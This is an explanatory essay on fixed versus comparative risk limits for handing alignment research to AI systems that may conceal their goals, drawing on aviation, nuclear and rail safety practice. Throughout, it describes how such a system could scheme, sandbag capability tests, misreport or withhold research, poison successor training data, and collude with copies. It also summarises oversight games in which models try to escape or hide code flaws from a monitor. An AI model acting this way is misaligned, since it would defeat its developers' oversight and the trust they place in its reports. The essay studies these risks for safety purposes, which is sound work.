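# Fixed and comparative limits on the risk that an AI alignment researcher hides its goals

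## Trusting an AI researcher that may hide its goals

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to find out when they do not. Until recently people did nearly all of this work. Some leading developers now plan to give much of it to AI systems, because human researchers are few and slow and the systems they must keep safe improve quickly. But the AI doing the research might itself have aims its developers never intended, and might conceal them. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a given system does not, so a developer that goes ahead accepts some probability that its AI researcher is hiding such aims. People who study the problem disagree about how large a probability is acceptable, and about whether to fix that number in advance or judge the risk against what would happen otherwise.

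### Hidden goals, and why tests can miss them

The danger of hidden goals is usually called scheming in technical writing. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define it as AI systems "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". The definition covers any misaligned goal, such as gaining computing power or preserving the system's present values through the next round of training, if the system does better by concealing the goal and plans accordingly. An AI researcher that is merely careless and misreads its data is an easier problem, because it doesn't try to hide its mistakes.

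Suppose a developer gives an AI a thousand tasks, each with an opportunity to cheat, and the AI never cheats. An honest AI would behave this way, but so would a dishonest AI that suspected a test and expected better opportunities later. The result distinguishes them only to the extent that the dishonest AI would have cheated more often, and one that reasons well about its situation may not cheat at all. Tests of ability have the same weakness. Balesni and colleagues describe a system with very dangerous hacking skills that underperforms on purpose and receives a medium rating, and they note that experimenters have already caught models pretending to be less capable than they are.

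An AI can hide its goals only under certain conditions. Balesni and colleagues think that in the most worrying cases, the AI's goals would stay the same from one interaction to the next, probably because training had written them into the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The AI would also be able to reason at some length inside the network, where nobody can read its reasoning. If it could only work out a plan by writing in ordinary language, its overseers could read what it wrote, and if its goals changed from session to session, it would not get far with a plan.

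### What the research job adds

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets as a milestone an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that this is worth aiming for because building such a researcher is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher, which could then help them build the superintelligence. He thinks the researcher is much easier to build, but acknowledges that others dispute this.

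An AI alignment researcher with hidden goals could do a great deal of damage without doing anything that looks like an attack. It could misreport an experiment, design a safety method with a subtle flaw, or hide a useful result. Carlsmith points out that even supervisors who can tell good research from bad may not get the good research, because a scheming system can withhold work it is capable of doing. Balesni and colleagues count a significant delay to alignment research as an unacceptable outcome, even without any loss of control.

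How easily people would notice an AI researcher misleading them depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith separates work judged by whether a measured score went up, work that resembles ordinary science or mathematics, and conceptual work, which people can evaluate mostly just by thinking about it. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, and he is fairly optimistic about checking it, but some is conceptual. A system that wanted to mislead its developers could limit its errors to the work they cannot check.

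An AI working inside a developer's lab could also tamper with the data used to train the next model, for instance by adding knowledge of the developer's safety procedures. A developer can replace a scheming coding assistant that causes trouble, but an AI alignment researcher helps build its own replacement and may help write the tests that the replacement must pass.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

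An expert-level AI researcher can still work under human supervision. Carlsmith reserves the word "hand-off" for the stage at which people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure the research is safe or good. A hand-off in this sense goes further than delegation, because AI systems do the alignment research and make the related decisions, and people could no longer fix the problem if the systems turned out to be hostile.

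Trusting an AI is different from letting it make decisions. People trust an AI when they put it in a position to do them serious harm and rely on it not to. They let it make decisions when it determines what happens next, either openly or because the person who signs off always agrees. Suppose an AI writes and runs all the code for a laboratory's safety experiments, faster than anyone can read it, while a committee of researchers picks every project. The committee still makes the decisions, but it is trusting the AI, which could falsify any result. In another laboratory, the AI decides which experiments to run, but a hostile AI would gain little from that power because people rerun the important experiments and can cancel the programme at any time.

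Hidden goals are mainly a problem of trust. Even an honest and obedient AI could weigh risks differently from the people it works for, which would make it unwise for them to let it set the direction. A low probability of hidden goals therefore does not settle whether they should. In practice, relying on an AI's reports and letting it make decisions tend to go together, because a committee that knows its situation only through an AI's briefings decides little for itself.

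The line between keeping control of an AI and handing it off is also unclear. A company's owners would lose everything if every employee turned on them at once, yet nobody says they have given up control, because laws, rivals and the employees' differing interests make such a revolt unlikely. Whether a developer has handed off control therefore depends largely on how many checks on the AI remain and how independent of it they are. Those checks can disappear one at a time, so a developer could hand off control without anyone having chosen when. This is a problem for any limit that somebody has to apply at a particular moment.

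### How far the automation has gone

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published measurements of Claude's involvement in its AI research and development. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that the measurements use a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to an AI that works with no human in the loop. At "leads", one level below the top, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and Claude was fully autonomous in none of it.

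These figures depend on the judgement of Claude, the system whose role they measure. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how much AI went into them, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels.

Software also does most of the monitoring. Raj writes that around 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August, and that an automatic monitor checked every action they took and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Individual researchers also supervise their own agents, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much of the oversight is human.

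METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has since spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result: since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR found that people remain in control and use the models mostly as research assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon. It estimated that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called that number very uncertain.

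Outsiders have to take much of the judgement behind these results on trust, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real gain. This warning matters more for alignment, because the conceptual part of the research is the hardest to verify. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

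On these accounts, no handoff has taken place at Anthropic, but the company has quickly moved closer to one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI claims strong progress towards its goal of having, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment, which is close to the tool a handoff would need. The published numbers do not directly measure whether people could still notice and undo hostile work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that existing data consist mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not show whether oversight can keep pace, and proposes metrics to fill the gap.

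### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Balesni and colleagues split the risk from a scheming AI into three factors:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it will scheme)

The first factor is whether the system understands its situation well enough to deceive strategically. The second is whether it is inclined to, and the third is how much harm follows if it tries, given its skills and the safeguards around it. They offer the formula as a way to organise an argument, and warn that current methods of estimating the numbers that go into it would very likely give miscalibrated results.

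Invented numbers can illustrate how the risk changes. A closely watched coding assistant might have a 50 per cent chance of being able to scheme, a 10 per cent chance of scheming if able, and a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it schemes. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. For an AI alignment researcher after a handoff, the first factor is 1, because an AI that does expert research on deception can presumably deceive. The second factor stays at 10 per cent. Few checks remain, so the third might be 80 per cent. The risk is now 1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is eighty times as high, although the researcher is no more inclined to scheme than the coding assistant. The loss of checks accounts for a factor of forty.

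A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a specified unacceptable outcome in a specified setting. A developer can argue that the system is too weak to scheme, that it is too weak to do harm, or that safeguards would hold even if it tried. The formula also shows that all of these arguments become hard to make after a handoff, which leaves the developer to argue that the system is not inclined to scheme. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues judged that the science behind such claims was too immature to support a safety case's core argument.

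In the example, the alignment researcher still has a 10 per cent probability of hidden goals after passing every test. The probability of catastrophe after the handoff is different, because catastrophe can also have other causes. An honest AI might make a mistake that nobody catches, or a rival's system might do the damage. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent when the researcher has no hidden goals, the total is 12.5 per cent, made up of 8 per cent from the case where it has hidden goals and 5 per cent of the remaining 90.

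Whether a handoff with a 12.5 per cent risk of catastrophe makes matters worse depends on the alternative. If the alternative is to keep human researchers in charge while less careful rivals race ahead, and that carries a 15 per cent risk, the handoff lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If the alternative is a pause that holds, with a 6 per cent risk, the same handoff with the same AI raises the risk by 6.5 points.

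A reassuring statement about one of these quantities is easily mistaken for a statement about another. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. That claim was about contributions to catastrophe, so in principle it could be true of a model with a considerable chance of hidden goals, if the model were too weak to do much to pursue them.

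### Fixed and comparative limits

A fixed limit is a maximum tolerable probability that people set in advance and apply whatever the alternatives are. Drink-driving law works in a similar way, using blood alcohol as a proxy for the chance of a crash. Most European countries forbid ordinary drivers to exceed half a gram of alcohol per litre of blood, even if they have no other way to get home.

Under a comparative limit, a handoff is acceptable if its total risk is lower than that of the alternative. Patients often think about surgery this way. An operation that kills one patient in fifty is a good idea for a disease that would otherwise kill one in five, if the operation works, but not for a sore knee.

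A fixed limit can apply to the chance of hidden goals or to the chance of catastrophe, while a comparative limit applies to the change in total risk. The closely watched coding assistant has a 5 per cent chance of scheming and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe that way, so it would fail a 1 per cent limit on hidden goals but easily meet a 1 per cent limit on catastrophe. The alignment researcher, with a 12.5 per cent risk of catastrophe, meets a comparative limit if the alternative is the race but fails it if the alternative is the pause. A developer with a fixed limit of 10 per cent on catastrophe would have to refuse the handoff in both situations, and one with a limit of 13 per cent could go ahead in both.

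## How engineering decides what risk is acceptable

Aviation and nuclear regulators have used fixed limits for decades, some as low as one in a billion. An AI handoff with a 12.5 per cent risk of catastrophe looks absurd beside those limits, but they are expressed in particular units. Engineers also often arrived at them by comparing a new machine with something people already accepted.

### One in a billion per flight hour

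In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the designs of new airliners. To show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough, manufacturers can follow the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). They list possible "failure conditions", such as the loss of all flight controls, and grade each by its effects. A condition is "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or lower. A "hazardous" condition, which might kill or badly injure a few people, may be a hundred times as likely.

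The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flying hours, and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that the systems of the new aircraft should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. To check this, somebody would have had to analyse every dangerous failure on the aircraft and add up the probabilities, which the authority found impractical. It therefore assumed that an airliner had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

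10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The hundred was a convenient assumption, the tenth was a rough estimate, and the one in a million was roughly the risk air passengers already faced. This famous fixed limit is therefore based on a comparison with the recent past, and nobody deriving it worked out how many deaths the public should accept.

The FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, so an aircraft with many such conditions can have a much higher total risk. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours. A condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.06 times, on average, in the life of the whole fleet. That fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the condition to occur in the service life of all aircraft of the type. But with a hundred such conditions,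 the same fleet would have six catastrophic accidents, on average. The FAA stresses that its figures are not goals for the accident rate and intends them only for hazards that are "statistically controllable".

A low calculated probability of failure isn't enough for the FAA to approve an aircraft design. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is. And if experience shows that a failure condition can happen, the FAA won't accept a calculation that puts its probability below one in a billion.

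The closest thing in aviation to a hidden goal is a latent failure, a fault that is present but unnoticed. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such faults where they can, or to install monitors that reveal them. Where this is impractical and one more failure would bring the aircraft down, the manufacturer must keep the probability that the hidden fault is present to one in 1,000 or less. It must also show that, if the fault is present, the probability of the further failure is no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The combination must still meet the one-in-a-billion target, so if the hidden fault has a probability of one in 1,000, the other failure can have a probability of at most one in a million per flight hour.

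Applied to an AI researcher, this method would mean assuming that it has hidden goals and asking how well the other safeguards would work. A developer can usefully ask this before a handoff. After the handoff, few other safeguards remain, so the answer is bound to be bad.

### Reactors and the risks people already run

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took longer to state acceptable risk in numbers. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes how early regulators judged that a plant posed no undue risk without specifying how much risk that allowed. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor core partly melted, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC better explain its safety objectives.

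The best-known limit to come out of this is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed such a limit in 1981. It reasoned that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would then happen about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. The group accepted that such accidents would sometimes happen and planned for the industry to continue after them.

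The goals that the NRC finally adopted in 1986 cover the risk to people who live near a nuclear plant. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The same percentage applies to cancer deaths among people within ten miles. For example, if other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the plant may add a yearly risk of one in two million. The NRC thought this risk low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry about the plant.

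Another of the 1986 goals is that the risk nuclear power poses to society should be "comparable to or less than" the risk of generating electricity by viable competing technologies. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had proposed a numerical version of this comparison. It cited an estimate that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours. It proposed to reject any nuclear plant expected to cause more than ten delayed cancer deaths for the same output, which was the low end of the coal estimate, and to aim for fewer than two.

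This is one way to turn a comparative limit into a fixed one, but the fixed limit doesn't change when the alternative does. If coal plants became cleaner, the limit would stay at ten deaths until somebody changed it, and a nuclear plant could meet it while being more dangerous than a coal plant.

The NRC uses these numbers to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. Plants must comply with the regulations, but the NRC doesn't use the numbers to decide whether a particular plant gets a licence. In 1990 it considered the uncertainties in the calculations too large for that, though it called the core-damage figure a useful benchmark for judging the regulations.

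Choosing a number was sometimes easier than defining the event it applied to. In 1986 the NRC proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not say exactly what counted as large. After several years of work, its staff found that any definition they could devise would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve, and in 1993 the NRC let them stop. Anyone who sets a limit on "catastrophe" from AI will have the same trouble, probably with less agreement about what the word covers.

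### At least as good as the old one

Railway engineers can often decide what risk is acceptable without a numerical limit. Under a French principle called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", a new transport system must be no more dangerous in total than a comparable existing one. Because the principle compares total danger, designers can accept more of one hazard in return for less of another. A new signalling system might introduce software faults that the old one couldn't have, and still pass if it prevented enough collisions.

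European Union rules on railway risk, adopted in 2013, also let engineers show that a change is acceptable by comparing it with a similar system. That system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today, so an engineer can't justify a poor signalling system by comparing it with a worse one.

Comparisons between an AI handoff and its alternative usually lack this restriction. In the earlier example, the handoff beat a race among careless developers that carried a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. No railway authority would accept such a race as a reference system. The railway rule therefore supports a comparative limit only where the alternative is acceptable.

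### Britain's two lines

British safety regulation combines a fixed limit with a weighing of costs. The framework comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which explains it most fully in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Above an upper line, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going. Below a lower line, it is broadly acceptable and regulators usually leave it alone. Between the two lines, people may run the risk for its benefits, provided that it is "as low as reasonably practicable".

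In law, that phrase means that an employer must pay for a safety measure unless the expense is grossly disproportionate to the risk, as HSE explains in its earlier guidance on nuclear power stations. So a measure can be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it would prevent. The nearer a risk is to the upper line, the more the employer has to spend on reducing it, and near the lower line it may not be worth spending anything.

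HSE puts the upper line at a one-in-1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and one in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. Actual risks are normally far lower. In 1999/2000, work killed about one in 21,000 construction workers and one in 13,000 workers in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing). Most of the work of making these industries safer reduces risks that are already below the upper line.

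HSE's reasons for combining the two approaches bear directly on the choice between a fixed and a comparative limit for AI. It bases a fixed limit on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, regulators who rely on such a limit may base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, and so overestimate risks and impose excessive costs. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that, but it sets no upper bound on risk, so large enough benefits could justify almost any danger. HSE thinks society regards some risks as unacceptable, either because harm is too likely or because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood".

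The framework is less rigid than its numerical limits suggest. HSE calls it a conceptual model and says that what people tolerate may differ between peace and war. But the limits have spread well beyond HSE's own decisions, and industry widely uses them to judge calculated risks, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, which criticizes the practice.

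### What a fixed target needs

Engineers estimate how often an airliner's flight controls will fail by multiplying figures for individual components, because failures expected once in a billion hours are too rare to measure directly. If one component fails once in 100,000 hours, and its backup has a one-in-10,000 chance of not working when needed, the chance that both fail is one in a billion per hour. Tests and service records can supply the two component figures, although the FAA admits that data on component failures are usually imprecise and tells manufacturers to allow for this conservatively.

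No comparable data exist for hidden goals. No component of an AI system develops them at a known rate, and each new model differs enough from the last that earlier models are a doubtful guide. Tests do not supply the missing data, since a scheming AI may behave well in them. Engineers facing milder versions of this problem have usually left the part that is hard to quantify out of the calculation. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of errors by pilots and maintenance crews, so it assesses whether the required actions are reasonable and within a crew's abilities. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts a disciplined development process instead, with more rigor where a malfunction would do more harm.

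The NRC's 1983 policy statement left sabotage out of its safety goals because there was no basis for measuring the risk, but the commissioners still intended to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. An AI that conceals its goals is much more like a saboteur than a worn valve, because it can choose to act when safeguards are weakest. If the NRC was right about sabotage, a developer may have to control the risk of scheming without being able to tell whether it has met a numerical target.

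New technology starts without data, so the FAA builds extra caution into the design of a novel system, follows it in service, and relaxes the caution as evidence comes in. This works because a fault found in service leaves time to fix the remaining aircraft, whereas a failed handoff might leave nobody able to fix anything.

#### A unit of exposure

A risk limit of one in a billion needs a unit, such as aviation's "per flight hour." For an AI researcher, the choice of unit can greatly change how much total risk the limit allows. One system that ran continuously for a year at the aviation rate would have about a one-in-114,000 chance of a catastrophic failure. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform ran the same risk every hour, the expected number of catastrophic failures would be about 0.26 a year.

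Neither calculation suits hidden goals very well, because a system that already has them at the handoff does not acquire them at some rate per hour, and all 30,000 copies of it would have them together. It makes more sense to measure the risk per handoff. There is a precedent in aviation, where the FAA does not let a manufacturer average a risk over the whole flight if the failure matters only in one phase, such as take-off. But the one-in-a-billion limit does not carry over to the new unit, so someone would have to make a new case for a limit per handoff.

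Rates also suit hazards that recur. With 100 reactors, a core-damage rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years means about one such accident a century, and the industry can learn from it, as it did from Three Mile Island. An irreversible handoff happens only once, so there is no long run to average over. If developers hand over control gradually, they might learn something at each step, as long as they can still reverse the earlier ones.

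#### Safeguards that fail separately

Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Suppose two monitors each miss one hostile act in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one act in a million. If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a fault they share, both will miss about one act in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Aircraft manufacturers therefore have to look for common causes, such as a design error or a maintenance mistake that affects several systems at once.

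Adding copies does not protect against a design fault, because every copy has it. HSE recommends backups designed separately by different people, but warns that this may bring only a modest benefit when the task is complex. In software experiments, designers working independently on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes.

An AI research workforce may consist largely of copies of one model, and a developer may well use a closely related model to check their work. Training will have affected all of them in the same way. AI systems with the same hidden goals could also help each other on purpose, a difficulty engineers don't usually face with parts like valves, which may fail together by bad luck.

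#### A regulator that can refuse

Britain's nuclear inspectors can stop a reactor from operating. As HSE describes the system, an operator needs a licence before it starts building, and the inspectorate grants one only when satisfied with the safety of the design. Each reactor shuts down periodically for inspection and may not restart without the inspectorate's consent. The industry helps choose the members of the commission that oversees HSE, but the law forbids the commission to tell HSE what to decide about a licence. Operators must meet certain basic standards even if doing so puts them out of business.

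AI developers have mostly invited their own reviewers. METR could publish its disagreements with Anthropic, but it had no power to deny the company a licence. Governments could give independent reviewers that power by law, and doing so depends less on scientific progress than the other conditions for a workable fixed target do. But reviewers would also need evidence. After a handoff, much of the evidence about an AI system would come from AI systems, which, unlike a broken pressure gauge, might have a motive to mislead them.

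### Limits for disasters that happen only once

The best-known attempt to limit the risk of a single, irreversible catastrophe comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the air or the sea and burn up the planet. Arthur Compton, who directed part of the project, reportedly decided that the work should stop if the chance of this was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, according to this account, and the project carried out its first test in July 1945.

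The evidence for the figure is thin. It comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In his memoir, published three years earlier, Compton gave no number and remembered demanding a firm conclusion that the bombs could not ignite the air or the sea. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had checked the problem, later insisted that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable. A 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues supports the view that nobody was really working with probabilities. It finds that fusion in the air would always lose more energy as radiation than it released, but still recommends more work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis unsatisfactory.

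The story is still influential enough that some writers call the estimated probability of losing control of advanced AI the "Compton constant". Taken at face value, the figure of three in a million illustrates why limits on individual risk are badly suited to a disaster that kills everyone. It is about thirty times lower than the yearly risk of one in 10,000 that HSE allows for a member of the public, so each person alive in 1945 could have considered their own risk tolerable. But with about 2.3 billion people in the world, the expected number of deaths was nearly 7,000, and the disaster would have killed everyone at once.

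Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, made this kind of calculation in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). The paper examined the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people had feared that the collider might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group used this to derive an upper bound of two in 100 million on the chance of catastrophe, and offered it as reassurance.

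Kent multiplied that bound by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. A more cautious bound from another group allowed for 60,000. Few people would approve a physics experiment that they expected to kill 120 bystanders. He then asked what limit would be consistent with how governments already regulate radiation. Even without valuing future generations, he arrived at about one in 10¹⁵ per year, and he thought a respectable case could be made for a far lower limit.

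Kent recognised that his argument was limited, because the actual risk could be lower than the upper bound and the Brookhaven physicists also had theoretical reasons for thinking the catastrophe impossible. His criticism applies only to the claim that the bounds were reassuring by themselves. That criticism seems right, and it would apply equally to an AI developer who called a one-in-a-million risk of extinction negligible because people accept larger risks when they drive.

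But Kent's limit was easy to accept in one respect, because the world would have lost some physics but been no less safe if the collider had stayed off. In 1942, Compton had to consider that Germany might build a bomb first, although he wrote in his memoir that even Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind. Germany surrendered in the spring of 1945, before the bomb was tested. A comparative limit would presumably have become stricter then, while a fixed one would have stayed the same.

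When HSE forbids an activity, the danger from it normally goes away. An AI developer may not be able to remove the danger by stopping. If the catastrophe in the earlier example would kill everyone, and its probability is spread evenly over ten years, the handoff exposes each person to a 1.25 per cent risk of death a year, which is 125 times HSE's limit for the public. The pause, at 6 per cent in total, is 60 times the limit, and the race is 150 times the limit. A regulator who applied the limit strictly would have to reject all three, even though one of them would happen anyway.

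## Limits proposed or adopted for AI

Regulators wrote many of their limits for aircraft and reactors as probabilities, but no authority has yet done so for an AI catastrophe. A few researchers have suggested numbers, mostly for human extinction, and a survey has asked the public what risk they would accept. AI developers have mostly stated their limits in words and based them on a model's capabilities.

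### Limits on risk and limits on ability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early case for numerical risk limits. All three were researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They distinguish risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given size may be, from capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which the developer must act, usually by adding safeguards. At the time, some companies had defined which systems were too risky to release, but only in terms of ability.

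Testers can measure many of a model's abilities fairly directly. Risk is much harder to estimate because it also depends on who uses the model, what it has access to and how well the safeguards work. A capability threshold only makes sense if somebody has judged that the risk at that level of ability is too high, but a developer can set one without estimating that risk.

Koessler et al. propose that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that decision to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a developer wants no more than a one-in-1,000 chance that a coding assistant causes a catastrophe by scheming, and believes there is a 10 per cent chance that such a model schemes. It can meet the limit if a scheming model would succeed no more than one time in a hundred. The developer stages sabotage attempts to find the level of hacking skill above which they succeed more often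 than that. This level becomes the capability threshold, and staff then only have to test each new model's hacking skill. If the 10 per cent guess is too low, the threshold could allow more risk than the developer intended, however precisely staff test.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They don't propose a number for the risk thresholds, which could play a more direct part if the estimates improve. They think regulators should ultimately set these thresholds. A company that profits from releasing a model is badly placed to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

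This advice does not fit an AI alignment researcher well. The researcher will be able to scheme, so it will exceed any capability threshold meant to identify systems that can, and after a handoff the developer would have few safeguards left to add. The developer would then need a limit on the risk itself, which Koessler and colleagues considered the kind of limit least ready for use.

They also discuss limits on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what already exists. They think such limits suit existing dangers better than new ones such as an AI escaping control. Cybercriminals could do harm before AI, which provides a baseline for comparison, but in 2024 there was hardly any baseline for rogue AI. A developer whose rivals run similar systems might now argue that those systems provide one.

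### One in 100 million per year

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, proposed a much more definite limit in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony as an expert in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said that the risk of extinction the human race would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". The limit covers extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks), including extinction caused by an AI with hidden goals or by a developer's mistake.

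Russell argues that the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs hits the Earth very roughly once in 100 million years, so his figure is about right. The limit is still fixed, because the chance of an asteroid impact doesn't depend on what AI developers do.

Russell has also reached a similar figure from nuclear power. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), apparently a press article that a blog reposted, quotes him as starting from an acceptable chance of a meltdown of one in ten million per year. Dividing that by ten to a hundred gives an acceptable chance of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion. This argument is weaker. The US limit on severe core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a thousand times looser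 than Russell's starting point. Dividing that limit in the same way would give between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The division is also hard to justify, because a meltdown might kill nobody outside the plant, and extinction is surely more than a hundred times as bad.

Someone who reasons from expected deaths would want a stricter limit than Russell's. With eight billion people alive, his limit of a one-in-100-million chance of extinction per year amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. Adrian Kent's limit of one in 10¹⁵ per year is ten million times lower, but it was for a physics experiment the world could do without. Russell's limit would still be strict for AI, since nobody has come close to showing that an advanced system meets it.

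Russell concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. The article also cites company leaders' estimates of the risk of catastrophe: 25 per cent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 per cent from Musk and 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google. These estimates have no time period, so they can't be compared directly with a yearly limit. A 10 per cent risk spread over a century is 0.1 per cent a year, which gives Russell's multiples. If the same risk were spread over ten years, the multiples would be one million to ten million.

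In the same testimony, Russell was asked whether anyone has a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction. He replied that it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. In his view, a developer has to show that the risk is tiny, and until it can, the lack of a good estimate is a reason not to go ahead. He also testified that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had told him the companies were in a race they couldn't pull out of. A limit that each company applies to itself would do little to stop such a race.

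### The Compton constant

The "Compton constant" is a quantity to be estimated, not a limit. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) sets no maximum for it, but cites quantitative limits in aviation and nuclear power as the reason to calculate it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-wrote the paper.

They have AI models play games against each other. In each game one model, the "Houdini", tries to get past oversight, and another, the "Guard", tries to stop it. In one game the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard reads the program for anything suspicious. In another, a model plays an AI that wants to escape from its developer. They use the results to give each model a rating like those used in chess, and relate that rating to the model's general ability. They then estimate how well weaker models could keep control of stronger ones, including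 by supervising a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last.

When the AI is 400 rating points ahead of its overseer in general ability, a gap that in chess would let the stronger player win about ten games in eleven, oversight succeeds an estimated 9.4 per cent of the time in the escape game, 10 per cent with the hidden flaw and 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game about deception. It succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game, but a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real oversight and that they told the models to deceive. The percentages therefore don't measure how likely a real AI researcher is to escape control. Still, on this measure, even a favourable result would be far from meeting the limits that inspired the work.

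PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark thinks the constant is about 90 per cent for a highly advanced AI. He wants several companies to calculate it by an agreed method, which he thinks would create political pressure for safety. It might, but two companies could agree on the calculation and still disagree about whether a result of 1 per cent was acceptable.

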